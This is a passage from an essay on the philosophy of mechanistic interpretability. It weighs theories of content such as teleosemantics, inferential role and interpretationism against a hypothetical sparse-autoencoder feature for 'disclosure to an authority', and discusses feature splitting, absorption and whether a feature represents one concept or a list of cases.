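In a language model, the consumers of a feature are the later layers, which turn the activation vector into a prediction. Gradient descent does the selecting during training, by repeatedly moving every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the prediction loss. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that this resembles natural selection closely enough for teleosemantics, because weights that reduce the loss persist much as traits that raise fitness do. They note that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in a definite direction, but they don't think this matters. They are probably right, since neither Millikan's theory nor Neander's depends on where new variants come from. A bigger difference is that gradient descent doesn't select from a population of rival networks.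 Garson's looser notion of selection fits training better, if we count a weight's earlier values as the variants that training dropped.

The mathematics of training has a place for both theories. Let $L$ be the loss on a piece of text, $a$ the strength of the activation vector along the feature's direction, and $w$ a weight in an earlier layer. The part of the update to $w$ that passes through the feature is proportional to

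$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial w}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial a$ is how fast the loss changes as the feature becomes more active, and it depends on what the later layers do with the feature. $\partial a/\partial w$ is how fast the feature's activity changes with the weight, and it depends on the earlier layers and the text. When more activity would lower the loss, training adjusts $w$ to increase it. Millikan's theory is mainly about $\partial L/\partial a$, while Neander's needs both factors, since she has to show what the earlier layers respond to and that training favoured that response.

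Training the SAE does not give a feature a function in the model. It selects dictionary entries that reconstruct activation vectors with few entries active at a time, and the model's later layers had adapted to those vectors before the SAE was trained. A feature therefore has a function in the model only if its direction already contributed to the model's computation during the model's own training. An artefact, in this sense, is a dictionary entry whose direction has no such history.

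To apply Millikan's theory to the running example, suppose that the feature makes words about consequences, such as "fine" or "penance", more likely. Take the invented sample from the discussion of statistical theories, in which the feature was active on 300 disclosures and 50 variable declarations, and suppose that its activity changed the loss as follows:

| Texts on which the feature was active | Number | Average change in loss | Total change |
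| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosures that go on to mention consequences | 240 | −0.3 | −72 |
| Other disclosures | 60 | +0.1 | +6 |
| Variable declarations | 50 | +0.1 | +5 |

Training kept the feature because it lowered the loss by 61 overall, and its activity on disclosures accounts for that reduction. Training pushed weakly against its activity on variable declarations, but separating them from disclosures may have needed capacity that the model used better elsewhere. So on Millikan's theory the feature represents disclosure and is in error on variable declarations. The effects on the loss exclude the disjunctive reading, which the activation counts alone could not do. That reading would be much stronger if the feature had also lowered the loss on variable declarations, by predicting something useful about code, because its success there would have helped to explain why training kept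 it.

Millikan's theory may also make the feature's content too specific. The feature helped only when words about consequences followed, so its content may be "words about consequences are coming". Critics raise a similar objection about the frog. Snapping at a fly didn't help if the fly was infected or a crow was standing nearby, so the theory seems to imply that the frog's state means "food that is not infected, with no crow about". Millikan can exclude constant background conditions, such as gravity, because content has to vary with the state. But upcoming words vary with the feature, so this reply doesn't exclude them.

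Neander's theory excludes them easily, since the earlier layers can't respond to words that haven't arrived, but it has trouble with style. If disclosures in the training text were nearly always formal, the earlier layers may have learned to respond to formal language, and training may have favoured this only because formal language went with disclosure. The feature would then be like the kimu's state. It would represent formal language on Neander's theory and disclosure on Millikan's, and rewriting a customs declaration in slang would test only what Neander's theory implies. Her theory also may not apply to such a feature at all. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* explains that Neander restricts it to low-level, non-conceptual cognition, and representing disclosure to an authority is hardly low-level or non-conceptual.

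### Contents about the world or about text

A frog needed a real fly to eat, but the later layers of a language model needed only that the text continued as texts about disclosure usually do. A confession in a novel met that condition as well as one in a court report. If next-token prediction is all that training selects for, then on Millikan's theory the feature's obvious content is that the text describes a disclosure, whether or not one took place.

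Some philosophers conclude that predicting text gives a model's states no function that concerns the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* treats both the function of next-token prediction and its standards of success as internal to language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that a function that involves the world is hard to find in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns only to predict text. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a model might build a picture of the world because that helps it predict text, but a false part of the picture would not be defective for being false if it helped with prediction just as well.

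The opposing argument is that representing the world helps a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next word is easier to predict with some grasp of physics. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts an argument by Jacob Andreas, who treats text as evidence of whatever produced it. A single document usually reflects one author's consistent point of view, so encoding authors' beliefs and intentions may be the most efficient way to compress many documents. Similarly, a model might predict better if it represented whether an admission was sincere, because sincere and false admissions are followed by different text.

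Experiments give this argument partial support. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Small classifiers given only the model's activations identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) similarly reports that a model trained only to predict the next token of programs came to encode the state that a program would be in. But good prediction doesn't guarantee that a model encodes such states. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes models that predict the next step of a route almost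 perfectly but often fail to encode the street network, and so produce impossible routes.

These successes are evidence that prediction can produce more than detectors for words. But a list of moves determines the position on the board, and a program's text and input determine its state, whereas no text determines whether the penitent really stole the money. The experiments therefore support contents at the middle link of the causal chain, what the text says, and leave open whether any extend to the event.

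It is easier to find a causal connection between a model and events than to find a function in the model that concerns those events. *The Vector Grounding Problem* compares a model to a person who has never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because other people's words connect them to it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise holds that if models refer to things, they do so because people's practice of referring leaves traces in language. *The Vector Grounding Problem* looks mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback as the source of the function. In this method, people rank a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards those they prefer. If the raters reward truth, a false answer fails by a standard outside the text. The instructions and examples in a prompt might also set such a standard for a single conversation.

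This is plausible for a model's answers, but a function of the whole model doesn't automatically belong to each of its features. The disclosure feature would have to contribute to answers that the raters rewarded for being true, for example about what travellers must declare. Some philosophers of biology hold that recent selection determines function, so a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. On that view, the later training could replace the function the feature acquired in pre-training. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the choice between words and the world "tricky", but thinks that language models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world.

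Whether the feature represents disclosures or descriptions of them matters little in deciding whether it represents one concept or several. It matters more to a company that has built an alarm on the feature, because a story about a whistleblower would be a false alarm if the feature represents disclosures, but a correct detection if it represents descriptions of them.

### Swampman, coextensive contents and Shea's theory

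In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an accidental collision of particles that produces an exact replica of him in a swamp. The replica, Swampman, talks just as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no history of selection, so according to teleosemantics his brain states have no functions and represent nothing, which many people find absurd.

Defenders of teleosemantics reply that something can appear designed when it isn't. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that assembles a perfect copy of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the tank. Nothing ever gave the gauge the function of measuring fuel, so it isn't broken, though we are tempted to say it is. Millikan and Neander add that a theory of content is about what content really is, just as the theory that water is H₂O is about what water really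 is. A liquid that merely looked and tasted like water wouldn't refute that theory, and on their view Swampman doesn't refute theirs.

The equivalent for a language model would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. It would produce the same text and have the same features, but according to teleosemantics, none of those features would represent anything. If content depends on history, an analyst who has a model's weights but not its training data lacks some of the facts that determine what its features represent.

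Fodor's main objection is that functions are too coarse. If every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's pond was a fly, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things were equally good for it, and its evolutionary history doesn't settle which description is right. The usual reply is that selection *for* a property requires the property to play a causal role, as the heart's pumping did but its thumping didn't. This helps less with the frog, because it got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both properties played a causal role. Neander makes the same point with an antelope gene that alters haemoglobin and so increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope reach higher ground and richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. An appeal to function therefore needs a further rule, such as Millikan's or Neander's own, to pick out one content.

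The causal reply is more useful for a network. Suppose that 480 of the 500 disclosures in the training text are in formal language. Comparing the other 20 with formal texts that contain no disclosure, such as leases, can show whether disclosure or formality explains why the feature survived training. If the feature lowered the loss on the informal disclosures and raised it on the leases, the explanation is disclosure. But this kind of comparison can't distinguish between properties that apply to exactly the same texts, such as "disclosure to an authority" and membership in a complete list of its cases.

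Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory also appeals to function but does not require an evolutionary past. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea allows functions to come from evolution, learning or design, provided that the process stabilises successful behaviour. Swampman's internal states have no settled contents at first but acquire them as he learns from success and failure. The accidental file of weights would acquire them too if somebody trained it further. If its weights stayed fixed, it could at most learn within a single conversation.

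Shea also requires the system to exploit a relation between the state and what it represents. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can represent fire only to a system that uses it because it carries that information. By this requirement, the two features that are active on the same texts but have different effects represent different things. The later layers use one to predict consequences, which exploits its correlation with disclosure. They use the other only to choose formal pronouns, which exploits its correlation with formal language, so it represents formality even though it is active on every confession in the sample.

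Teleosemantics also has difficulty with sophisticated concepts, though this is less serious for a network than for an animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such concepts as the most serious problem for these theories, because it is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured a response to democracy or quarks. In training, any subject that people write about affects the loss, so disclosure to an authority could easily have played a part in training a language model, even though it had no obvious part in the evolution of our brains.

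### Inferential role and holism

Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed theories in which a state's content depends on its role in reasoning. The clearest case is the word "and". Somebody who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", means *and* by the word, and there is nothing else to know about its meaning. Inferential role theories treat other concepts the same way, though their roles are far more complicated.

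A feature's role consists of what activates it and which inferences it supports. If the feature stands for disclosure to an authority, it should support some of the same inferences in every context, including the confessional and the customs form: the recipient now knows something they may not have known before, they have the standing to act on it, and the speaker can't easily take it back. If the feature supports only inferences about absolution in one context and only inferences about import duty in the other, the disjunctive reading is more plausible. Different inferences alone wouldn't establish that reading, because a single concept combines with whatever else the model represents, and disclosure to a priest has different consequences from disclosure to a customs officer.

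Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then made an appropriate inference, advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Whatever the researchers had edited therefore had a narrower inferential role than an ordinary belief.

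Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised the best-known objection to theories of this kind. If every inference involving a concept contributes to its content, a view called meaning holism, then changing any inference changes the content, and two people who disagree about anything connected with dogs don't share the concept of a dog. We could avoid holism by counting only the inferences that define the concept, such as the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried". But that requires a principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and since Quine's criticisms in the 1950s many philosophers have doubted that such a line exists. Fodor and Lepore reject both options and conclude that hardly any concepts expressed by single words are built out of simpler ones.

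Holism would be awkward for interpretability. If a company trained its model on new customs rules, this would slightly change what the disclosure feature leads to. Under holism, the feature's content would change too, and its old label would become false. We could instead look for similar content, and say that the content is nearly the same if 97 of 100 conclusions survive the change. But counting gives equal weight to losing "the officer now knows" and losing "the officer wears a uniform", and giving the conclusions different weights brings back the question of which ones define the concept.

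Inferential role also has difficulty explaining reference. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, and coherence alone doesn't determine which of them fits our world. A feature could have all the right connections to other features without any of them being about anything outside the model. This is less of a problem for deciding whether a feature represents one concept or several, since differences in role can distinguish two contents even if role alone doesn't determine what either refers to.

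### Interpretationism and Chalmers's advice

Interpretationists start with the whole system, whereas the theories so far start with an internal state and try to explain what gives it content. In the 1970s, Davidson asked how somebody who knew only a speaker's behaviour could work out what the speaker believes, wants and means. David Lewis posed a similar problem about a man called Karl, but gave the interpreter every physical fact about him. Daniel Dennett later developed a related view, the intentional stance, in which we understand a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires and using these to predict what it will do.

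On a view like this, the disclosure feature has content only through its place in an interpretation of the whole model. An analyst would try out "disclosure to an authority", "formal language" and other labels, and keep the one that makes the best sense of what the model does. Two labels may do this equally well, and Dennett could then accept that the feature's content is indeterminate, as he does for the frog's state. The approach also needs behaviour steady enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive signs of stable plans in the way language models play games, but don't think the evidence is enough to tell whether the models have beliefs and desires.

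Chalmers updates Lewis's problem for AI, where researchers can know nearly everything about a system's computations. The task is to work out what the system believes, wants and supposes from its algorithm, its activations and the relevant facts about its environment. Chalmers thinks nobody has anything close to a complete theory of content, which would make this straightforward. Many existing theories rely on information principles, which tie a state's content to what the state correlates with, on use principles, which tie it to what the state brings about, or on both. According to Chalmers, information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use does better with abstract concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate, so theorists increasingly appeal to both. Chalmers expects at least partial theories to be possible, perhaps for certain systems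 or attitudes, and sees AI as a good place to test them.

This suggests giving more weight to a feature's use when the concept is as abstract as disclosure to an authority, and considering its causes when its use fits several labels. Chalmers also raises the possibility, which none of the labels considered so far allows for, that a feature is a trait of the model rather than a representation. Templeton and colleagues found a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but a model can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so the feature may be such a trait. Similarly, a feature that is active while a model is itself disclosing something might be part of how the model discloses, and represent nothing.

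When a theory relies on history or environment, an analyst may not know the relevant facts. Chalmers suggests falling back on narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. For instance, an interpreter could use a description such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This also avoids the Swampman problem, because an accidental copy of a model would have the same narrow content. However, narrow content leaves out the connection to the world that Millikan and Shea want content to have.

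The table applies each theory to the same invented facts. The feature is active on many disclosures to authorities and a few variable declarations, including some in the training text. Breaking its response to disclosures also ends its response to variable declarations, but not the reverse. It stays active when an analyst rewrites the disclosures in slang. In every kind of disclosure, its activity makes the model predict text in which the recipient now knows something and may act on it. This effect lowered the training loss on disclosures but raised it on variable declarations.

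| Theory | Verdict on the feature | Observation that would reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crude causal theory | It means "disclosure or variable declaration" | Further testing shows that variable declarations don't activate it |
| Dretske's information | It means a disjunction at best, because variable declarations activated it during training | No variable declaration in the training text activated it |
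| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | It means disclosure, and variable declarations activate it by mistake | Its response to variable declarations survives without its response to disclosures |
| Millikan's consumers | It means that the text describes a disclosure, and is in error on variable declarations | Its activity on variable declarations also lowered the training loss |
| Neander's response functions | It means disclosure as the earlier layers detect it, if the theory covers such concepts at all | Slang versions of the disclosures don't activate it, but formal texts of other kinds do |
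| Shea's exploited relations | It means disclosure, because the later layers rely on its correlation with disclosure | The later layers use it only to choose formal pronouns |
| Inferential role | It has one content, close to "disclosure to an authority" | Its activity on confessions and on customs forms supports no common conclusions |
| Interpretationism | It means "disclosure to an authority", if that label makes best sense of the model's behaviour | Another label makes better sense of the behaviour |

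## One general concept or a list of cases

Suppose one of these theories can account for error, so that the disclosure feature is wrong whenever it is active on a variable declaration. The feature could still represent either the general concept "disclosure to an authority" or a list of its cases, from confessions to fault reports. If the list is complete, it applies to exactly the same texts as the concept, so on both readings variable declarations are errors and all the other activations are correct. A theory that only separates correct activations from errors therefore can't determine which of the two the feature represents.

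Philosophers call descriptions coextensive when they apply to the same things. In an example from W. V. Quine, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. A surgeon could keep an animal alive without kidneys, and we could then see which description somebody applied to it. No such test is possible for "triangular" and "trilateral", because a figure with three angles must have three sides. A list of the five kinds of text an analyst has seen is like the heart and kidney case, because some disclosures aren't on it. If the list covered every possible kind, it would be like the triangle case, because no text, real or invented, could fall under the concept without also being covered by the list.

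*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* avoids the problem through its definition of a concept. It contrasts a Platonic view, on which a concept exists independently of its instances, with a class-nominalist view, on which a concept is the set of its instances. It adopts something close to the class-nominalist view because researchers already infer and check labels from examples. The general concept and the complete list are then the same thing, and researchers can measure how well a label fits a feature by comparing two sets. But this also makes every feature stand for a single concept, the set of inputs that activate it. In one illustration, a neuron is active on both tigers and cars, and it is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary that has no word for "tiger or car". An analyst who wants to know whether the disclosure feature is more like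 "tiger" or more like "tiger or car" needs a criterion beyond the sets themselves.

### Projection to new cases

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about induction. Call something "grue" if somebody examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. Goodman showed that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition is a disjunction that mentions a date, since which words need such a definition depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before the date and to green things not examined by then. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green"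 as "examined before the date and grue, or not examined by then and bleen". Goodman concluded that we project "green" to new cases because people have often used it in past predictions.

An analyst's sample is ambiguous in the same way, since the five contexts fit "disclosure to an authority" and "one of these five kinds" equally well. But the analyst can run the model on other kinds of disclosure rather than rely on past habits of speech. If the feature is active on many of them, the list of five is wrong, though someone could always add the new kinds to the list after each result.

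The longer the list gets, the harder it is to believe as an account of how the network works. A network has a finite number of weights, while people keep inventing new offices, forms and reporting lines. If the feature is active on kinds of disclosure that first appeared after training, the network can't have stored entries for them and must be responding to something they share with older kinds. What they share may not be the general concept, since a new tax form might activate the feature just because it resembles a customs form. The best evidence for the general concept therefore comes from new kinds that don't otherwise resemble any of the old ones.

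Projection can also test a list that covers every case. Jade is either jadeite or nephrite, two minerals with different chemistry, and Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that this undermines inductions about jade. If 50 samples of jade are all green, but we then learn that all 50 are jadeite, we have little reason to expect nephrite to be green. Similarly, an analyst can check whether a pattern found in one kind of context holds in another. Suppose the feature is more active on a confession when the penitent volunteers the information than when the priest has to draw it out. We should expect a similar difference when travellers talk to customs officers if the feature represents one concept, but we have no particular reason to expect it if the feature represents two separate things.

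Still, some inductions about jade are good. Both minerals are tough, and learning to carve one teaches a person a good deal about carving the other. The category "jade" is useful for predicting how a stone will carve, though it is a poor guide to its chemistry. Whether the disclosure feature behaves like one concept or two may likewise depend on what we want to predict.

Geometry limits which lists a feature can stand for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* explains that the vectors that activate a feature in a ReLU SAE all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the feature is active at two vectors, it is also active at every vector on the line between them. In the earlier example, its activity was 1.1 on the confession and 0.4 on the customs form, so it would be 0.75 at the vector halfway between them. The limit is mild evidence against arbitrary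 lists, but it may exclude very little in practice, because there may be no texts whose vectors lie between those of the listed cases. The limit doesn't apply to Top-k SAEs, where the region that activates a feature can consist of several separate pieces.

### Natural properties and short descriptions

David Lewis proposed in 1983 that the difference between green and grue lies in the world and not in our habits. Some properties, such as mass and charge, mark real similarities between things, and Lewis called these perfectly natural. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. If two meanings fit someone's use of a word equally well, Lewis would choose the more natural one.

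Unlike Rupert's restriction to natural kinds, this proposal doesn't exclude disclosure to an authority, because naturalness comes in degrees. But a definition of either "authority" or "customs form" in terms of mass and charge would be unimaginably long, and nobody knows which would be longer. Lewis also identified a property with the set of its possible instances. On that view, the general concept and the complete list pick out the same property, so neither is more natural than the other. At most, naturalness gives us a reason to prefer the general concept to a partial list, or to "disclosure or variable declaration".

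Comparing the lengths of descriptions in an ordinary vocabulary is more practical, and can separate coextensive descriptions because it is about the descriptions themselves. Suppose that texts fall into 1,000 kinds. Picking out one of 1,000 items takes $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits, or about ten yes-or-no answers, so a list of five kinds costs about 50 bits. If there are also 1,000 words for general concepts, including "disclosure" and "authority", a rule that combines these two costs about 20 bits, ignoring grammar. The rule is 30 bits shorter than the list, but other vocabularies give different results:

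| Vocabulary | Rule | List of five kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has words for "disclosure", "authority" and each kind of text | 20 bits | 50 bits |
| Has one word for "disclosure to an authority" | 10 bits | 50 bits |
| Needs three simpler words to express "disclosure" and three to express "authority" | 60 bits | 50 bits |
| Has one word for the five kinds taken together | 20 bits | 10 bits |

This is Goodman's point about "grue" again. Anyone who is free to choose the vocabulary can make either description the shorter one.

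The result also depends on how many of the concept's cases the feature covers. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 kinds are disclosures to an authority. If the feature is active on only five of them, the rule must also specify which five. Picking one of 40 takes about 5.3 bits, which brings the total to about 47 bits, hardly less than the list. If the feature is active on 38 of the 40, naming the two exceptions brings the rule to about 31 bits, while the list takes 380. The vocabulary matters much less in this case. Andrei Kolmogorov showed in the 1960s that, for sufficiently expressive languages, switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation manual. A 40-bit manual could reverse an advantage of 30 bits, but not the rule's advantage of nearly 350 bits here.

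The most relevant vocabulary for describing a feature is arguably the network's own. Suppose the disclosure feature depends on two units in an earlier layer, one active when somebody gives information and the other active when the recipient has official standing. The general rule is then short in the network's terms, regardless of which words English has. If the feature instead depends on five separate detectors, one for each kind of text, the list better describes how the network works. The length of a description then depends on the network rather than on our language, but only once researchers have decided what the units of the earlier layer are. If they used an SAE to find those units, whether the rule or the list is shorter may depend on the size of the SAE's dictionary.

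### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, several narrower features often replace a broad one, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature that Bricken and colleagues found for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into three features, active on letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Similarly, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". An analyst could easily recognise features like these as parts of a whole.

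Some splits are much less orderly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, and the model had to supply the other. Whether that other name comes first or second in the sentence is a simple fact with two possible values, but the SAE spread it over at least ten features. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with no apparent meaning, and the sets hardly overlapped. An analyst who looked at only one of these features would see an arbitrary list and miss that it was a fragment of a simple fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, likewise report that SAEs tend to "over-split" what is intuitively a single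 concept.

The SAE's loss helps to explain this. Suppose that the activation vector for every disclosure is the sum of a shared component and a component for its kind, such as confession or customs. Suppose also that there are five kinds, and that all of the components have length 1 and are at right angles. Three possible dictionaries then compare as follows, ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes:

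| Dictionary | Features active per disclosure | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One general feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One general feature and five specific ones | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Five specific features, each including the shared component | 1 | 0 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

Unless $\lambda$ is very large, the five specific features give the lowest loss, and there is no general feature. The model still has the shared component, however. It makes up half the squared length of each of the five directions, so any two of them have a cosine of 0.5, whereas unrelated directions would usually have a cosine near zero. An analyst who finds five features in a large dictionary should therefore check what their directions have in common before concluding that the model has only a list, although the common part might be formal language.

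*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation marks that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. This leaves no feature for punctuation in general, though the model's behaviour may depend on that category.

In feature absorption, the SAE still has a general feature, but that feature is inactive on some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues showed how this happens using artificial data made from four concepts, each with its own direction. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. The researchers then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of it, occurred only alongside another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, and so missed a fifth of its cases. The feature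 for the rarer concept now pointed along the sum of the two directions, so the SAE needed only one active feature instead of two to represent both concepts, as in the table.

The "short" example mentioned earlier comes from an SAE with about 16,000 features that Google DeepMind trained on its model Gemma 2 2B. The main "starts with S" feature had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. This score combines how often a feature is right when it is active with how many of the relevant tokens it is active on. The main feature was not active on "short", but the model could still spell the word. Chanin and colleagues found that the feature for "short" pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature did. However, it was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature usually is on other words, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Silencing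 the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than silencing any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, silencing the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. They think their measure underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes over. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates of up to about 0.35 in a broader set of dictionaries, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. Absorption makes a feature look more like a list of cases than the model's own representation is. In the 40-kind example, a rule with two exceptions took 31 bits to state. If absorption had kept the feature inactive on 14 of the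 40 kinds, the rule and its exceptions would take about 94 bits, even if the model treated all 40 alike.

A general concept with special cases seems particularly hard for an SAE to recover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning is stable for features when turning one off doesn't change which values the others can take. Disclosure and its kinds violate this condition, since a text that contains no disclosure can't contain a confession to a priest.

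Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, which researchers call feature hedging. An SAE with too few features can lower its reconstruction error by merging concepts that tend to occur together, and this gets worse as the dictionary gets smaller. So when one feature at a small width corresponds to five at a larger width, counting features can't show whether the one feature merges five separate concepts or the five are fragments of a single concept.

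### Stability across dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find "canonical units", which would be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by adding features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. An added feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated what was already there. For GPT-2, a cosine of about 0.7 with the nearest existing feature roughly separated the two groups. In the smallest pair of dictionaries, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features were new by this standard, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

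An analyst could add the five specific disclosure features to the small dictionary in the same way. In the artificial example above, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the general feature, so it would barely count as a duplicate, even though half its squared length is perpendicular to the general feature. The distinction between new features and finer versions of old ones is useful but a matter of degree.

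To see whether features in large dictionaries could be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 features in one of their dictionaries. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The components accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, but the Einstein example shows that a feature with an obvious label can combine several general concepts with a fact about spelling. A component shared by the five disclosure features but inactive on unrelated features would support the single-concept reading, even if no feature in the large dictionary stood for disclosure in general.

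Leask and colleagues also explain why larger dictionaries can be further from the basic units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the nine because only one is active at a time, but using them doesn't shorten the description of an input. Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3$ bits, which equals the $\log_2 9$ bits needed to name one of nine combinations. If we also count the bits needed to describe the dictionary, the six features need fewer bits in total.

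Dictionaries of the same size also disagree when they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give an example in which SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Since many features appear in one dictionary but not another, the absence of the disclosure feature from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

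Even within one dictionary, the set of active features can change for no obvious reason. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reason that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", with some new ones for the colour. They added up to five compatible adjectives to each of 200 nouns or noun phrases and recorded which features were active at the noun. The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the original features. Bolik and colleagues doubt that the main cause is absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for yellow shovels, takes over from a more general one, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly the same pattern. In the model they examined most closely, many of the lost features had been active in earlier layers, and about 80% of these had an input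 near zero at the noun rather than a strongly negative one.

This affects how much we can learn from a feature being inactive. Suppose the disclosure feature is active on "customs declaration" but not on "signed customs declaration". Read literally, this would mean that the feature's content excludes signed declarations, and a list of its cases would look very odd. Given the instability that Bolik and colleagues found, it is more likely that the change in wording made the feature inactive. An analyst should try several wordings before adding an exception to the rule.

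Finding a general feature above several specific ones doesn't establish a general concept either. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for such hierarchies in SAEs trained on image models. They required, among other things, that a general feature be active whenever one of its specific features is. Most of the SAEs produced little more than two levels, and many of the groupings made sense, such as chickens under birds. However, one SAE, trained on CLIP, grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under a single feature. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and the researchers attribute the grouping to the word "pool". So what looks like a general concept can come from a shared word, even in an image model.

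They also found a softer form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as a specific one strengthens. A clear case of a concept can therefore activate the general feature less than a vague case does. An analyst who reads only the strongest activations of the disclosure feature might see unusual cases and miss the ordinary customs forms.

The "pool" case is one reason to check whether a simple rule about words could explain a feature's activity. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this for 1,000 features, using ten strong activations of each. A feature passes if one coherent concept best explains at least six of the ten and no rule about exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation or similar details is enough by itself. This is a sensible test of the surface reading, but it does little to rule out the disjunctive reading. If six of the examples were confessions to a priest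 and the other four were recipes, the feature could still pass as a feature for confession.

### One correct decomposition or several

Williams and colleagues question whether there are right units for SAEs to find, and *HiPACE* (2026) calls it an open question whether a uniquely correct SAE dictionary exists. These results therefore don't necessarily mean that SAEs haven't found the right units yet.

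Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't settle the matter, because SAEs can fail to find a correct answer even when one exists. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports training 200 SAEs on artificial data built from a known dictionary. None recovered the whole dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. A real network could likewise have a correct decomposition that every SAE has missed. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a dictionary can differ from the list of concepts that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. For example, if a model represents two concepts as one, a dictionary of its features should too.

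Suppose an SAE with 16,000 features has one disclosure feature, and an SAE with a million has five. If there is one correct decomposition, the two dictionaries can't both be right about this part of the model. Perhaps the five features are real and the small SAE merged them, in which case the general feature is an artefact and its apparent content reflects the SAE. Perhaps the general feature is real and the five are fragments of it. Or perhaps the model has both a shared component and five specific ones, as in the artificial example, and both dictionaries are wrong. To decide, we would need to find out which units the rest of the model uses.

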